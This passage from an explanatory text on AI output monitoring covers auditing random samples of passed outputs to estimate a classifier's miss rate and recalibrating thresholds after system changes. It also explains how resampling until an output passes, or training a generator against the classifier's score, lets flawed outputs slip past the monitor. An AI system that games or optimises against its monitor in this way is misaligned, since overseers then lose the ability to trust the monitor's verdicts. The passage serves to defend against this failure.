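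Once the monitor is running, reviewers need to inspect a random sample of the outputs that passed, including those with high confidence, because checking only flagged outputs can't reveal the flaws the monitor misses. In the running example, 1,000 randomly chosen passed outputs would contain about six flawed ones. If reviewers find six, they can estimate that about 570 of the 94,650 passed outputs are flawed. Together with the 400 the alarm caught, this gives an estimated miss rate of 59%, close to the true 60%. With a sample this small, though, reviewers could easily have found anywhere from two to eleven by chance. A larger sample would narrow the range.

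*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such audits. If the data can change in any way, labelled examples from the new source can be used to find the right threshold for each class, but unlabelled examples can't.

Developers should repeat the flaw tests and reset the threshold whenever the generator, the classifier or the classifier's instructions change. Resetting the threshold alone won't help if the classifier's confidence no longer separates flawed outputs from sound ones. The tests need flawed examples as well as sound ones, because false-alarm rates didn't reveal that De Negri and colleagues' probes were giving early warnings less often.

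### When outputs are chosen to pass

A score becomes weaker evidence when a system selects or trains its outputs to raise that score, even if nobody intends to fool the classifier. Suppose a monitor blocks low-scoring pictures and the system draws again until one passes. In the running example, each flawed picture has a 60% chance of passing. If every attempt at a difficult request is flawed and the attempts are independent, the chance that one passes within three tries is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

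Training a generator to raise a classifier's score also makes that score weaker evidence, even when the outputs improve, as the hands did in Wang and colleagues' experiment with HandEval. Developers who use a classifier to select outputs or train the generator therefore need a different check for monitoring, such as human audits or a detector that wasn't used to produce the outputs.
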